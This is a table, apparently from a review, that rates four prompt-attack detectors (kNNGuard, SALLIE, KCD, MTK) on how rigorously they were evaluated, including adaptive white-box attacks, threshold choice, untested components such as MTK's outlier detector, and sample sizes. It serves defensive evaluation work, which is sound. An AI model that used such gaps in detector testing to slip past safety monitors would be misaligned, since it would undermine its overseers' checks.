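The table's kNNGuard column is based on the abstract by Abdelfattah and colleagues and on Ronchetti's audit. The other columns are based on the main papers and outside tests. A dash marks a requirement that applies only to adaptive tests.

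| Requirement | kNNGuard | SALLIE | KCD | MTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and budget stated | No adaptive test | No adaptive test | No adaptive test | Yes: white-box, 1,000 search steps |
| Threshold fixed beforehand on realistic traffic | Not stated | Partly: fixed on validation data | No: chosen on test data | Partly: fixed, but on 200 curated prompts |
| Whole system attacked | – | – | – | Partly: all layers, but not the outlier detector |
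| Several surrogates | – | – | – | Yes: three, with one search method |
| Outside testers | Static tests only | None known | Static tests only | Static tests only |
| Worst setting reported | – | – | – | Partly: in the sweep, not in the headline |
| Repeated with redrawn banks | Static tests of banks with different prompt lengths | None reported | Repeated static runs | Static tests only, by outsiders |
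| Compared with refusals at a matched false alarm rate | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Each prompt scored on both conditions | – | – | – | No: separate rates multiplied |
| Enough prompts | – | – | – | Doubtful: rates suggest about 21 per setting |
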